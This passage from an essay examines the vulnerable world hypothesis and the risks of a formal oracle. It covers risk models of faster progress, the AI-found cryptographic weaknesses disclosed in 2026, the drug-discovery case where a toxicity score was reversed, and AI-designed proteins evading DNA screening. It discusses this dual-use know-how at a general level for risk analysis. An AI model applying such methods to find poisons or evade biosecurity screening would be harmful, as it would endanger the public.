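Nick Bostrom made this worry precise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

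His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
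- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Survivors might well rebuild afterward, so someone could accept the hypothesis and still reject Nesov's third premise. Bostrom also mentions a stricter version that covers only existential catastrophes.

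His main example is a world in which anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have faced a dilemma in that world. If he didn't explain the danger, he couldn't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, and if he did explain it, he would spread the secret. Easy bombs are one of four kinds of vulnerability:

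| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive force | Weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | Greenhouse gases that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
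| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Making people less destructive would help surprisingly little against the first type. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to devastate civilisation, might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to do so with a future technology, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving their number prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, a range of about 0.3 powers of ten. That is 10% of the possibilities if they span three powers of ten, and 5% if they span six.

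A formal oracle would not reveal a danger hidden by a false assumption in the question it was given. In 1954, American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of six million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. A formal oracle would have solved their equations correctly and given them the same wrong answer. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had earlier calculated that an atomic explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in that one.

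The lack of a black ball so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions. If each had a 0.3% chance of being a black ball, there was only a 5% chance of avoiding one, so the true rate is probably lower. But at a 0.3% rate, the next 1,000 inventions would have a 95% chance of including one. The record therefore can't rule out a very dangerous future, even ignoring that nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone.

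Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. He also doesn't share Nesov's conclusion. He thinks that stopping all invention is unrealistic, and that a permanent halt would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could. He would rather slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and he discusses much stronger policing and global governance as general remedies.

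### Collapse without a black ball

David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that harmless inventions could bring civilisation down by piling up. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, microchips, remote servers and supply-chain software, many of which would fail for all farms at once. If a system needs every one of its N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, then the whole system fails with probability

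1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

If each part has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, a system with 100 parts has a 9.5% chance, and one with 1,000 parts has a 63% chance. Manheim hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

The formula applies to systems with no backups, but engineers know how to build systems that have them. Manheim points out that computer networks survive failures well because their designers planned for failures, though mostly the ones they expected. He says the hypothesis needs three assumptions. At least one critical system, such as agriculture, must keep losing resilience for the sake of efficiency. Growth must not produce so much surplus that spare capacity becomes cheap. And some weaknesses must remain hard to find.

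A formal oracle could undermine the last of these, since "which five failures would black out this model of the power grid?" is an exact question. It could also make the first one worse. If a company asked for the cheapest supply chain, the oracle would remove every warehouse and spare part that didn't lower the cost.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn metaphor. He argues that each technology depends on earlier ones, so inventors don't draw at random, and researchers could map the possible technologies and locate the dangerous ones in advance. He compares this to a mechanic, who can find the fault in a car without knowing every one of its parts. The comparison makes the proposal look more feasible than it is, because mechanics learn from thousands of cars that have already broken down. A good map would also raise Szilard's dilemma again,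 because others could use it to find the dangerous technologies.

Ćirković also proposes that totalitarianism adds to the apocalyptic residual by creating many would-be destroyers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade. A novel can't show how large the effect is, but if it is large, a state that watched everyone to catch such people could create more of them.

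### When the machine works perfectly

The physicist Michael Nielsen uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a cheap and simple procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark could set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen hasn't checked the chemistry in detail, but the story illustrates how a civilisation could be safe only because of what it doesn't know.

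An oracle would quickly remove that sort of safety, even if it worked as intended. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen notes that a completely obedient AI could do enormous harm serving a doomsday cult. He developed this into a criticism of AI alignment in *ASI existential risk* (2025), arguing that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence would confer, whether people or the machine used it. The same understanding of quantum mechanics led to modern electronics, much of molecular biology and nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had the electronics and biology without the weapons.

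A formal oracle's answers could therefore be dangerous even if every method of confining its effects to those answers succeeded.

Nielsen also believes that alignment work can increase the risk. One of his examples is the work of Christiano, who wrote the original thought experiment about the box. In the 2010s, Christiano developed a method of training language models on people's judgements of their replies. The method made ChatGPT polite enough to be a huge commercial success, which helped start a race to build more powerful AI. Nielsen accepts that alignment reduces the chance of an AI escaping control. But he objects that it also makes powerful AI easier to sell, while companies have much less reason to pay for protection against what their customers, or anyone who copies their methods, might discover.

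Protein folding was the commenter's example, and AI can now predict the shapes of proteins well enough to help design new ones. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes efforts to do the same for viruses, which doctors already use to deliver gene therapies. The developers of Evo 2, a biological model, left all viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants out of its training data. Nielsen thinks users could almost certainly undo this with further training, and people working on gene therapy have a legitimate reason to try.

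Nielsen takes seriously the main reply to his argument, that people have dealt with thousands of dangerous innovations as problems arose and usually kept the benefits. In a postscript to the 2025 essay, he imagines telling people in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. They would have expected ruin, but law and government improved as well. He answers that this process needs time. For example, societies dealt with the danger of matches by changing their buildings, materials and laws rather than by making matches safe, and by 2014 the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety.

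A dangerous invention may need only one group to adopt it, while a defence such as a fire code needs almost everyone to. A formal oracle would speed up problem-solving for both, but the defence would still take a long time to be adopted. This difference is the best support I know of for Nesov's second premise.

It is unclear whether recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen thinks somebody will probably find one if present institutions continue, but says he is relying on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists find such recipes plausible because nature has surprised them so often, and that many economists don't because they lack that experience. By 2026 he preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, treating vulnerability as a matter of degree that changes with technology and institutions.

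### State risks and step risks

In a simple model, whether speed helps depends on the type of risk. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a situation, such as a world with thousands of nuclear warheads. A step risk comes with a particular change, such as the first use of a new technology, and doesn't depend on how long people waited before the change.

Suppose the state risk is 0.2% a year, and humanity needs 200 years and ten risky inventions to reach a safe condition. If each invention has a 3% chance of causing an irrecoverable catastrophe, the chance of survival is

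0.998²⁰⁰ × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.67 × 0.74 ≈ 49%.

Doubling the pace halves the number of years, which raises the chance of survival to 60%. But going faster may make each step more dangerous, because people have less time to test things and agree on rules. If the risk of each step rises to 5%, the chance of survival falls back to 49% and the advantage is lost.

A formal oracle might do much more than double the pace of technology. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that could replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. The table gives the chance of survival under three assumptions about haste.

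| Risk of each step | Present pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 3% | 49% | 60% | 71% |
| Rises with the square root of the speed | 49% | 53% | 35% |
| Rises in proportion to the speed | 49% | 44% | 3% |

In the middle row, the best pace is nearly twice the present one. In the bottom row, it is about 14% faster than now and hardly improves survival. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how the danger of a new technology depends on how quickly people develop it. In the model, even instant progress removes only the state risk, so survival can't exceed 74%, the chance of getting through ten steps with a 3% risk each.

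The balance also depends on how large the state risk is. According to *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, Bostrom judged the risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. If the state risk in the example were 0.02% a year, doubling the pace would gain less than two percentage points, and raising each step's risk from 3% to 3.2% would cancel that gain.

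Stopping altogether would avoid the ten steps, but the state risk would continue every year. At 0.2% a year, humanity would have a 67% chance of lasting 200 years, a 14% chance of lasting 1,000 and a 2% chance of lasting 2,000.

Natural hazards such as asteroids add very little to the danger of stagnation. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural events have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If those were the only risks, humanity would have at least an even chance of lasting 600,000 years. So stagnation is dangerous mainly because people would have to live indefinitely with the weapons and other hazards they have already created. If they could remove those hazards without inventing anything new, Nesov's advice would be much safer.

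### How growth could reduce risk

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, both economists, argue that concern for humanity's survival is usually a reason to speed up. Their first model has only state risk. The yearly danger δ depends on the level of technology A, and v(A) is the speed at which society passes that level. The probability of surviving forever is e⁻ˣ, where

X = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA.

Moving faster makes X smaller because the speed is in the denominator. For example, if society spends 50 years crossing a dangerous stretch of technology at a risk of 1% a year, that stretch adds 0.5 to X, and society has a 61% chance of getting through it. At double the speed, the stretch adds 0.25, and the chance is 78%.

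If the yearly risk of catastrophe, summed over all future years, is infinite, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, and a temporary speedup in technology can't make it more likely. If the sum is finite, speed improves the odds of avoiding one. Returning to a safer level of technology doesn't help, because society then has to go through the dangerous period again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The risk might be lower at first, but people would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century.

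This model gives no reason to expect that X is finite. The second one supplies a reason, which is that rich societies can afford to be careful. Society now chooses a number x between 0 and 1. It consumes Ax and faces a yearly risk of

δ = c·Aᵃ·xᵇ,

where c is a constant, a is positive, and b is greater than both a and 1. Better technology makes life more dangerous if nobody changes x, and a lower x buys safety by giving up some consumption. Take a = 1 and b = 2, and suppose technology improves fourfold. If society then lowers x from 1 to ½, the risk stays where it was and consumption still doubles. If it lowers x to ¼, consumption stays where it was and the risk falls by three quarters.

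A poor society accepts danger because it badly needs the extra consumption that comes with it. As people get richer, another unit of consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they choose more safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have also proposed it for pollution. Growth makes the safe period arrive sooner. Expecting growth also makes people more careful, since they have more to lose.

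The result holds only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough and somebody sets policy for society as a whole. Carl Shulman challenged the second condition in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version. States often develop dangerous weapons because they fear that a rival will conquer them, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. This seems to me the most serious objection to the economic argument, since the nuclear arms race was between two countries that were both growing richer.

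Another objection, given in an online *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's work, is that the earlier model tied risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks come from technology. The 2024 model makes risk depend directly on technology, and its creators believe it survives the criticism.

A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* worried about the case where risk is low now but will peak very high later, as it might with advanced AI. In the model, speed still improves the chance of survival, but that chance may be very low either way. If X were 10, doubling the speed would raise it from 0.005% to 0.7%. Someone who cared mostly about the next few centuries would do better to stay at a risk of 0.2% a year, where humanity could expect to last about 500 years.

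For step risk, which they call transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner have no such general result. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference to the total risk, and stopping reduces it. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the newest version of their paper on the harder case, where doubling the number of experiments per year more than doubles the yearly risk. There may then be a best speed, beyond which going faster increases the total risk. As long as there is any state risk, the best speed is above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that it "may easily be high", but the lower rows of the table show how much that depends on the effects of haste.

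The economist Charles Jones starts from the opposite assumption, that faster AI development does increase the risk, and asks how much risk would be worth accepting. In a simplified version of such a choice, people face a probability p of extinction, and otherwise their consumption becomes G times as large. If u(c) is the value of living at consumption c, and today's consumption is 1, they should accept when

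(1 − p)·u(G) > u(1).

Suppose a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in it. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, then u(c) = 6 + ln c, and people should accept up to a 28% chance of extinction for a tenfold increase in consumption, or 54% for a thousandfold increase. If the value of extra consumption levels off, as with u(c) = 7 − 1/c, the limits are 13% and 14%, so growth beyond the first tenfold increase justifies little additional risk.

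*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) found the same pattern in a more detailed model of transformative AI. When the value of extra consumption fell quickly as consumption rose, a planner would tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much faster the economy grew. These calculations give no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent, so anyone who accepts Nesov's fourth premise would tolerate much less risk.

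*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) found only weak evidence that speeding up scientific research in general adds much to the risk of extinction. It put the chance that faster science reduces existential risk at about 50%, partly because scientists are likely to work on solutions once a danger becomes obvious. It recommended treating faster science and lower technological risk as separate goals. That advice is reasonable for funders of ordinary research, since any one grant changes the overall pace very little, but it is less helpful for a machine that could change the pace tenfold.

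### Antidotes

Maxwell Tabarrok answered Bostrom in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He accepts that Bostrom's urn of possible inventions may contain black balls, but thinks each probably has an antidote, a technology that removes the danger. Better vaccines or protective equipment could be antidotes to an engineered disease. If so, drawing many balls at once is safer than drawing them one at a time, because an antidote may come out with its black ball.

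The benefit is smaller than it sounds. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50% chance of coming out first. If they draw ten at a time, the two have a one in eleven chance of coming out together, which raises the chance that the antidote arrives in time to about 55%.

Speed has a larger effect if a black ball takes time to do its damage. Suppose the antidote arrives ten years after the black ball, and each year in between carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 40%. Doubling the pace of invention shortens the gap to five years and reduces the risk to 23%.

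But a reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed out that an antidote has to be put to use as well as discovered, and asked whether anyone would feel safe if people discovered every possible technology tomorrow. A single use of a dangerous technology anywhere might do the harm, so the protection may have to work everywhere, all the time. If research takes four of the ten years and manufacturing and distribution take six, doubling the speed of research shortens the wait to eight years and lowers the risk only to 34%.

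Tabarrok replied that an antidote should by definition be cheap and powerful enough to counter the black ball when the two arrive together. The argument works with that definition, but it is then much less obvious that every black ball has an antidote.

Tabarrok also argues against stagnation, using an urn with only two balls, one that causes extinction and one that prevents it. Drawing a ball gives an even chance of a very long future, while drawing neither means waiting for a natural disaster. By the estimate of natural risk above, that wait would last about 870,000 years on average, so drawing gives a longer expected future if success would bring more than about 1.7 million years. This favours taking the risk eventually, but not soon, because we would lose almost nothing on that timescale by waiting a thousand years to improve the odds.

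Tabarrok is more persuasive about the dangers of Bostrom's remedies. States caused many of the deadliest events in history, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world government able to watch everyone could kill on a larger scale, with no rival to stop it. Some readers thought Tabarrok overstated Bostrom's support for such a government, since Bostrom presents the case for surveillance as one consideration to weigh against others.

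### Uneven acceleration

Most of the arguments for speed assume that everything relevant to safety gets faster together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can happen otherwise. Let the yearly risk be

δ = (1 + t)ᵏ / (1 + t)²,

where t is time in years. The top is technology, which makes life more dangerous as it improves. The bottom stands for protective tools and policies that improve on a schedule of their own. With k = ½, the risks over all future time add up to 2, and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology speeds up to k = 1½ and protection doesn't, the total becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

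This is Nesov's second premise in mathematical form. The economists' main model avoids the problem because its policy responds to technology, so faster growth also brings better protection. Which model fits better depends on whether protection improves as technology advances or simply as time passes.

A formal oracle would speed up some fields more than others unless people chose its questions to prevent this. It speeds up work whose results a program can score, which so far has meant mathematics and AI research much more than medicine or government.

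Nuclear weapons provide some evidence for both models. The first atomic bombs fell in 1945, but Bostrom notes that the superpowers had no reasonably secure way to retaliate after a surprise attack until the mid-1960s. For those two decades, each side had a reason to strike first in a crisis. Missile submarines, which were very hard to find and destroy, were part of the solution, and faster research might have produced them earlier. Diplomacy was another part. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, helped found the Pugwash conferences in the late 1950s, and Nielsen credits them with helping to make the later nuclear treaties possible. Those treaties depended on rival governments slowly coming to trust one another's promises, and it's hard to see how faster physics would have sped that up.

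## What happens when one answer serves both attack and defence?

Some answers are dual use, meaning they help people who want to do harm as much as people who want to prevent it. The clearest cases in 2026 were in cryptography, where AI models found weaknesses in several ciphers, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it.

Breaking a cipher is a formal question. In public-key cryptography, which protects most websites, each user has a public key that anyone can use to lock a message and a private key that unlocks it. A program can test a proposed private key by locking a random message with the public key and checking whether the proposed key unlocks it. Guessing keys is hopeless, because there are far too many and a nearly right key scores no better than a wrong one. So code-breakers look for a general method. A scoring program could generate 1,000 new pairs of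 keys, give a candidate method only the public ones, and count how many private keys the method recovers in an hour.

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) notes that a complete break is very easy to confirm, since anyone can run the code and watch it recover keys. He explains that it is harder to check a method that only makes an impossibly long search somewhat shorter. A proof in Lean can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem states the right thing.

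Defenders and attackers both ask whether a cipher can be broken. Cryptographers trust a cipher mainly because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If a formal oracle searched for a break and found nothing, they would trust the cipher much more, provided the oracle wasn't hiding one. If it did find a break, the people who rely on the cipher could replace it before a thief learned the method, or a thief could use the method before they replaced it.

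### The weaknesses that Anthropic published

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked against a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. These first findings did little harm because they affected no system in production, and the attack on HAWK gave people a good reason not to adopt the method.

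HAWK belongs to post-quantum cryptography, a family of ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key ciphers in common use, so governments want to replace them before anyone builds one. Many of the replacements depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper but seems extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. Structured lattices follow a repeating pattern, which makes the keys shorter but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

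On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. One describes an attack on some structured lattices, though the attack would need a quantum computer. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic had shown the results to the US government and outside cryptographers before publishing them. Anthropic thought the results had no practical consequences for current systems, but they lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

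Several of the outside cryptographers, who had received the results on 16 November, belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which released its assessment on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that using the new attack on the current US standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. The result matters because, if designers scaled the standards up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The group expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but didn't know whether an improved version would threaten any practical system.

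The group still advised everyone to continue the switch, since a much smaller quantum computer could break the older ciphers. It also recommended combining two ciphers based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems that let engineers swap ciphers quickly.

NIST (2026), the US agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their plans to adopt the standards.

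CIRG also asked AI companies to report failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort each attempt took. Anthropic had found no better attack on any mainstream lattice cipher using an ordinary computer, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG considered this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. Such reports are among the few products of code-breaking that mostly help defenders, because a failed attack is of almost no use to an attacker.

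### The weaknesses that the companies withheld

A separate set of discoveries caused much more alarm. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects classified networks, told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. In a release quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

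The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster switch.

The warning came two days after the lattice papers and named no algorithms, so it was unclear whether the two were connected. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that they were not. He said the discovery was new and valid, and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

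On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and said the post-quantum standards did not share them. But both companies moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography.

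The next dispute was about who may do this research. On 6 December, Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI work on cryptography at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The sources said the NSA was considering a rule requiring security clearances for sensitive work and another giving the agency the first look at any significant finding. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

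### Why timing decides who gains

An adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them whenever a break becomes available. Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, expressed the resulting danger as an inequality. Suppose secrets must last x years, replacing the cipher takes y years, and an adversary will be able to break it in z years. Some secrets will then leak if

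x + y > z.

For example, suppose secrets must last 10 years, the replacement takes 5 and the break comes in year 12. A message sent in year 1 can safely become readable in year 12, because it only had to stay secret until year 11, but one sent in year 4 has to stay secret until year 14. The three years of data sent between years 2 and 5 are therefore exposed. If the break comes in year 6 instead, all five years of data sent before the replacement is finished are exposed, along with any recordings of messages from the past four years, which no replacement can protect.

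| Years to replace the cipher | Years until the break | New messages exposed | Old recordings exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12 | 3 years | None |
| 5 | 6 | 5 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 12 | None | None |
| 2 | 6 | 2 years | 4 years |

Digital signatures are less urgent, because an attacker who breaks one can forge new documents but gains little from old recordings. This may be why an American order of June 2026 requires agencies to replace the key-exchange methods in their most important systems by 2030 but gives them until 2031 for signatures. They have until 2035 to finish everything else. NCSC's *PQC migration roadmap unveiled* gives the same final date for Britain, and the NCSC pointed organisations to its timetable again after the American warning. If secrets must last ten years, an organisation that finishes in 2035 needs the old ciphers to hold until 2045. One that finishes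 by mid-2027, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to, needs them to hold only until mid-2037.

Few people expected ordinary mathematics to shorten z, the time until a cipher can be broken. Outsiders can partly follow progress towards a quantum computer because it is a huge engineering project, but an AI can find a mathematical shortcut in a private data centre without warning. A perfect formal oracle would reduce z to almost nothing for its owner. It would also speed up some of the work of replacing a cipher, such as rewriting code, but somebody would still have to update hospital equipment, bank machines and satellites, and much of that hardware may not be updated until it is replaced.

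For everyone except the discoverer, z depends on how long the method stays secret. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If a rival found the same weakness 90 days later, secrecy would have protected about three months of messages. That is half of a six-month switch but only a twentieth of a five-year one, so withholding a break is most useful to organisations that act quickly on the warning. The 90-day figure is a rough guide at best because it measures general ability, and a rival with an equally good model might overlook this weakness for years or might already have found it.

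In July, before the more serious discoveries, Green thought that AI could hardly have become good at code-breaking at a better time. Willison (2026) quotes his reasoning that the world was already moving to new ciphers and AI could test them before everybody relied on them. HAWK and the lattice papers fit this reasoning well. For the old ciphers, an earlier or later date would have been better, because ten years earlier there would have been less valuable traffic to read, and ten years later the switch to new ciphers might have been complete.

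Green added the condition that AI must not undermine all of the hard problems cryptographers use. If P equalled NP and someone had a practical method for SAT, users of public-key ciphers would have nothing to switch to.

### When both sides improve

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked who gains when attackers and defenders both invest more. They concluded that, in several kinds of conflict, growing investment tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later.

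Flaws in software show why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. Defenders fix whatever they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed. On average there are

100 × p × (1 − p)

of these. When both sides find 10% of the flaws, attackers have nine to use. At 50% they have 25, but at 90% they are back to nine, and at 99% they have one. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later, the defenders have found almost everything that an attacker could find.

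If both sides had a formal oracle, each would find nearly all the flaws (p would be close to 1), and attackers would have almost none left to use. This is probably the most hopeful argument about dual-use answers, but it assumes that the two sides improve together. If attackers find 90% of the flaws while defenders still find 50%, attackers have 45 of every 100 flaws to use, which is more than they would have at any point where the two sides are equal.

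It also assumes that defenders can fix a flaw as soon as they find it. Phone makers can send out a software update in days, but a flaw in a cipher's mathematics can only be fixed by replacing the cipher, which takes years. Attackers can use the known flaw in the meantime. Better code-breaking on both sides would then help attackers for as long as old systems remained in service, even if the new cipher were perfect.

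Defenders have one advantage in cryptography that the model leaves out, which is that they design the system and can choose one with a large margin of safety. If an attack becomes a thousand times faster, a slightly longer key often cancels the improvement with little overhead. The lattice result worried cryptographers partly because it suggested that, for one way of enlarging structured lattices, this remedy would work less well than they had thought.

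### A drug-design score in reverse

Defenders have a harder task in chemistry and biology, because nobody can replace the human body with a version that resists poison. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case that shows how similar a helpful question and a harmful one can be.

Urbina worked at a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines. Its software proposed molecules and scored them, rewarding useful effects on the body and penalising predicted toxicity. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, the software listed about 40,000 molecules that passed a chosen threshold, including some known chemical weapons.

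The list of 40,000 molecules is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers made none of them, and many may be harmless or impossible to make, because a search for extreme scores also finds extreme errors, as in the earlier example of the chemist's simulator. Anyone who wanted to produce a real poison would also need ingredients that many governments control, and the skill to handle them safely. But the known weapons on the list showed that the score did track toxicity to some extent, and a formal oracle with a much better simulator would make fewer mistakes.

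The researchers had spent years using AI to avoid toxicity and had hardly thought about misuse. They pointed out that they could erase the list of molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate it.

The operator of a formal oracle would find it hard to refuse only the harmful questions, because they can look almost identical to legitimate ones. A chemist needs a score that predicts toxicity in order to avoid it, and someone looking for a poison could use nearly the same score with the sign of the toxicity term reversed. A determined user could also disguise the purpose of a scoring program, and no general method can work out what an arbitrary program does. Cryptography has the same problem, since a request to factor a large number might come from a student or from someone who has copied a bank's public key.

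It may therefore be easier to stop people when a design becomes a physical object. Most of the screening work since 2022 has concerned biology, where companies make DNA to order. Many of these companies compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software often missed. They had told the software's makers before publishing, and the improved software caught most, but not all, of the designs that the researchers thought likely to work. An independent organisation holds the study's sensitive data and decides which researchers may see it.

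Screening of this kind works only if nearly every supplier takes part, because a buyer refused by one company can try another. It also can't stop someone who has the equipment to make DNA themselves.

### Publishing, delaying and withholding

Nick Bostrom gave a name to the problem these researchers faced in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, because it may cause harm or help somebody else to cause it. Bostrom divides such hazards into many types, and three of them apply closely here:

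- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a list of toxic molecules or the code for breaking a cipher.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The knowledge that a certain kind of break exists is an example.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to a danger that people could already have found but had overlooked.

In December the companies and the NSA kept the data to themselves but had to reveal the idea, since they could hardly tell people to replace their ciphers without giving a reason. The NSA's guidance also drew attention to particular methods by telling operators to remove several that the government does not currently approve for its most sensitive networks. Matishak and Martin stress that the guidance does not call any of them broken, but within a day the software engineer Filippo Valsorda had used the list to infer which widely used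 cipher the discovery probably affected. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both main public-key methods were at risk.

These inferences could be wrong, and a person who believed them would still have to find the attack. But anyone who owned a formal oracle and knew that a break existed could ask for it. The idea that a break exists would then be nearly as dangerous as the data, and secrecy would work only against people without an oracle. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts argued that controls on research would harm national security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,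 however, thought it right for the government to decide who sees such work and when.

Secrecy causes harm even while it lasts. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, expects organisations that don't know what is broken to rush their upgrades, which could take important systems down. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. An agency that reads foreign messages benefits when a weakness isn't repaired, so a rule that told it about new weaknesses first would let an organisation responsible for both attack and defence choose between them. Investors also had to guess what was broken, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe how cryptocurrencies plunged during the week of warnings.

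The right policy seems to depend mostly on whether defenders can use the details. Publishing the attack on HAWK was easy to justify, because designers could learn from it and there was no traffic to steal. The list of 40,000 molecules would have helped poisoners far more than doctors, so the case for withholding it permanently is strong. Wittmann and colleagues could delay publication until the makers of screening software had updated most of it, because there were few makers and they could act within months.

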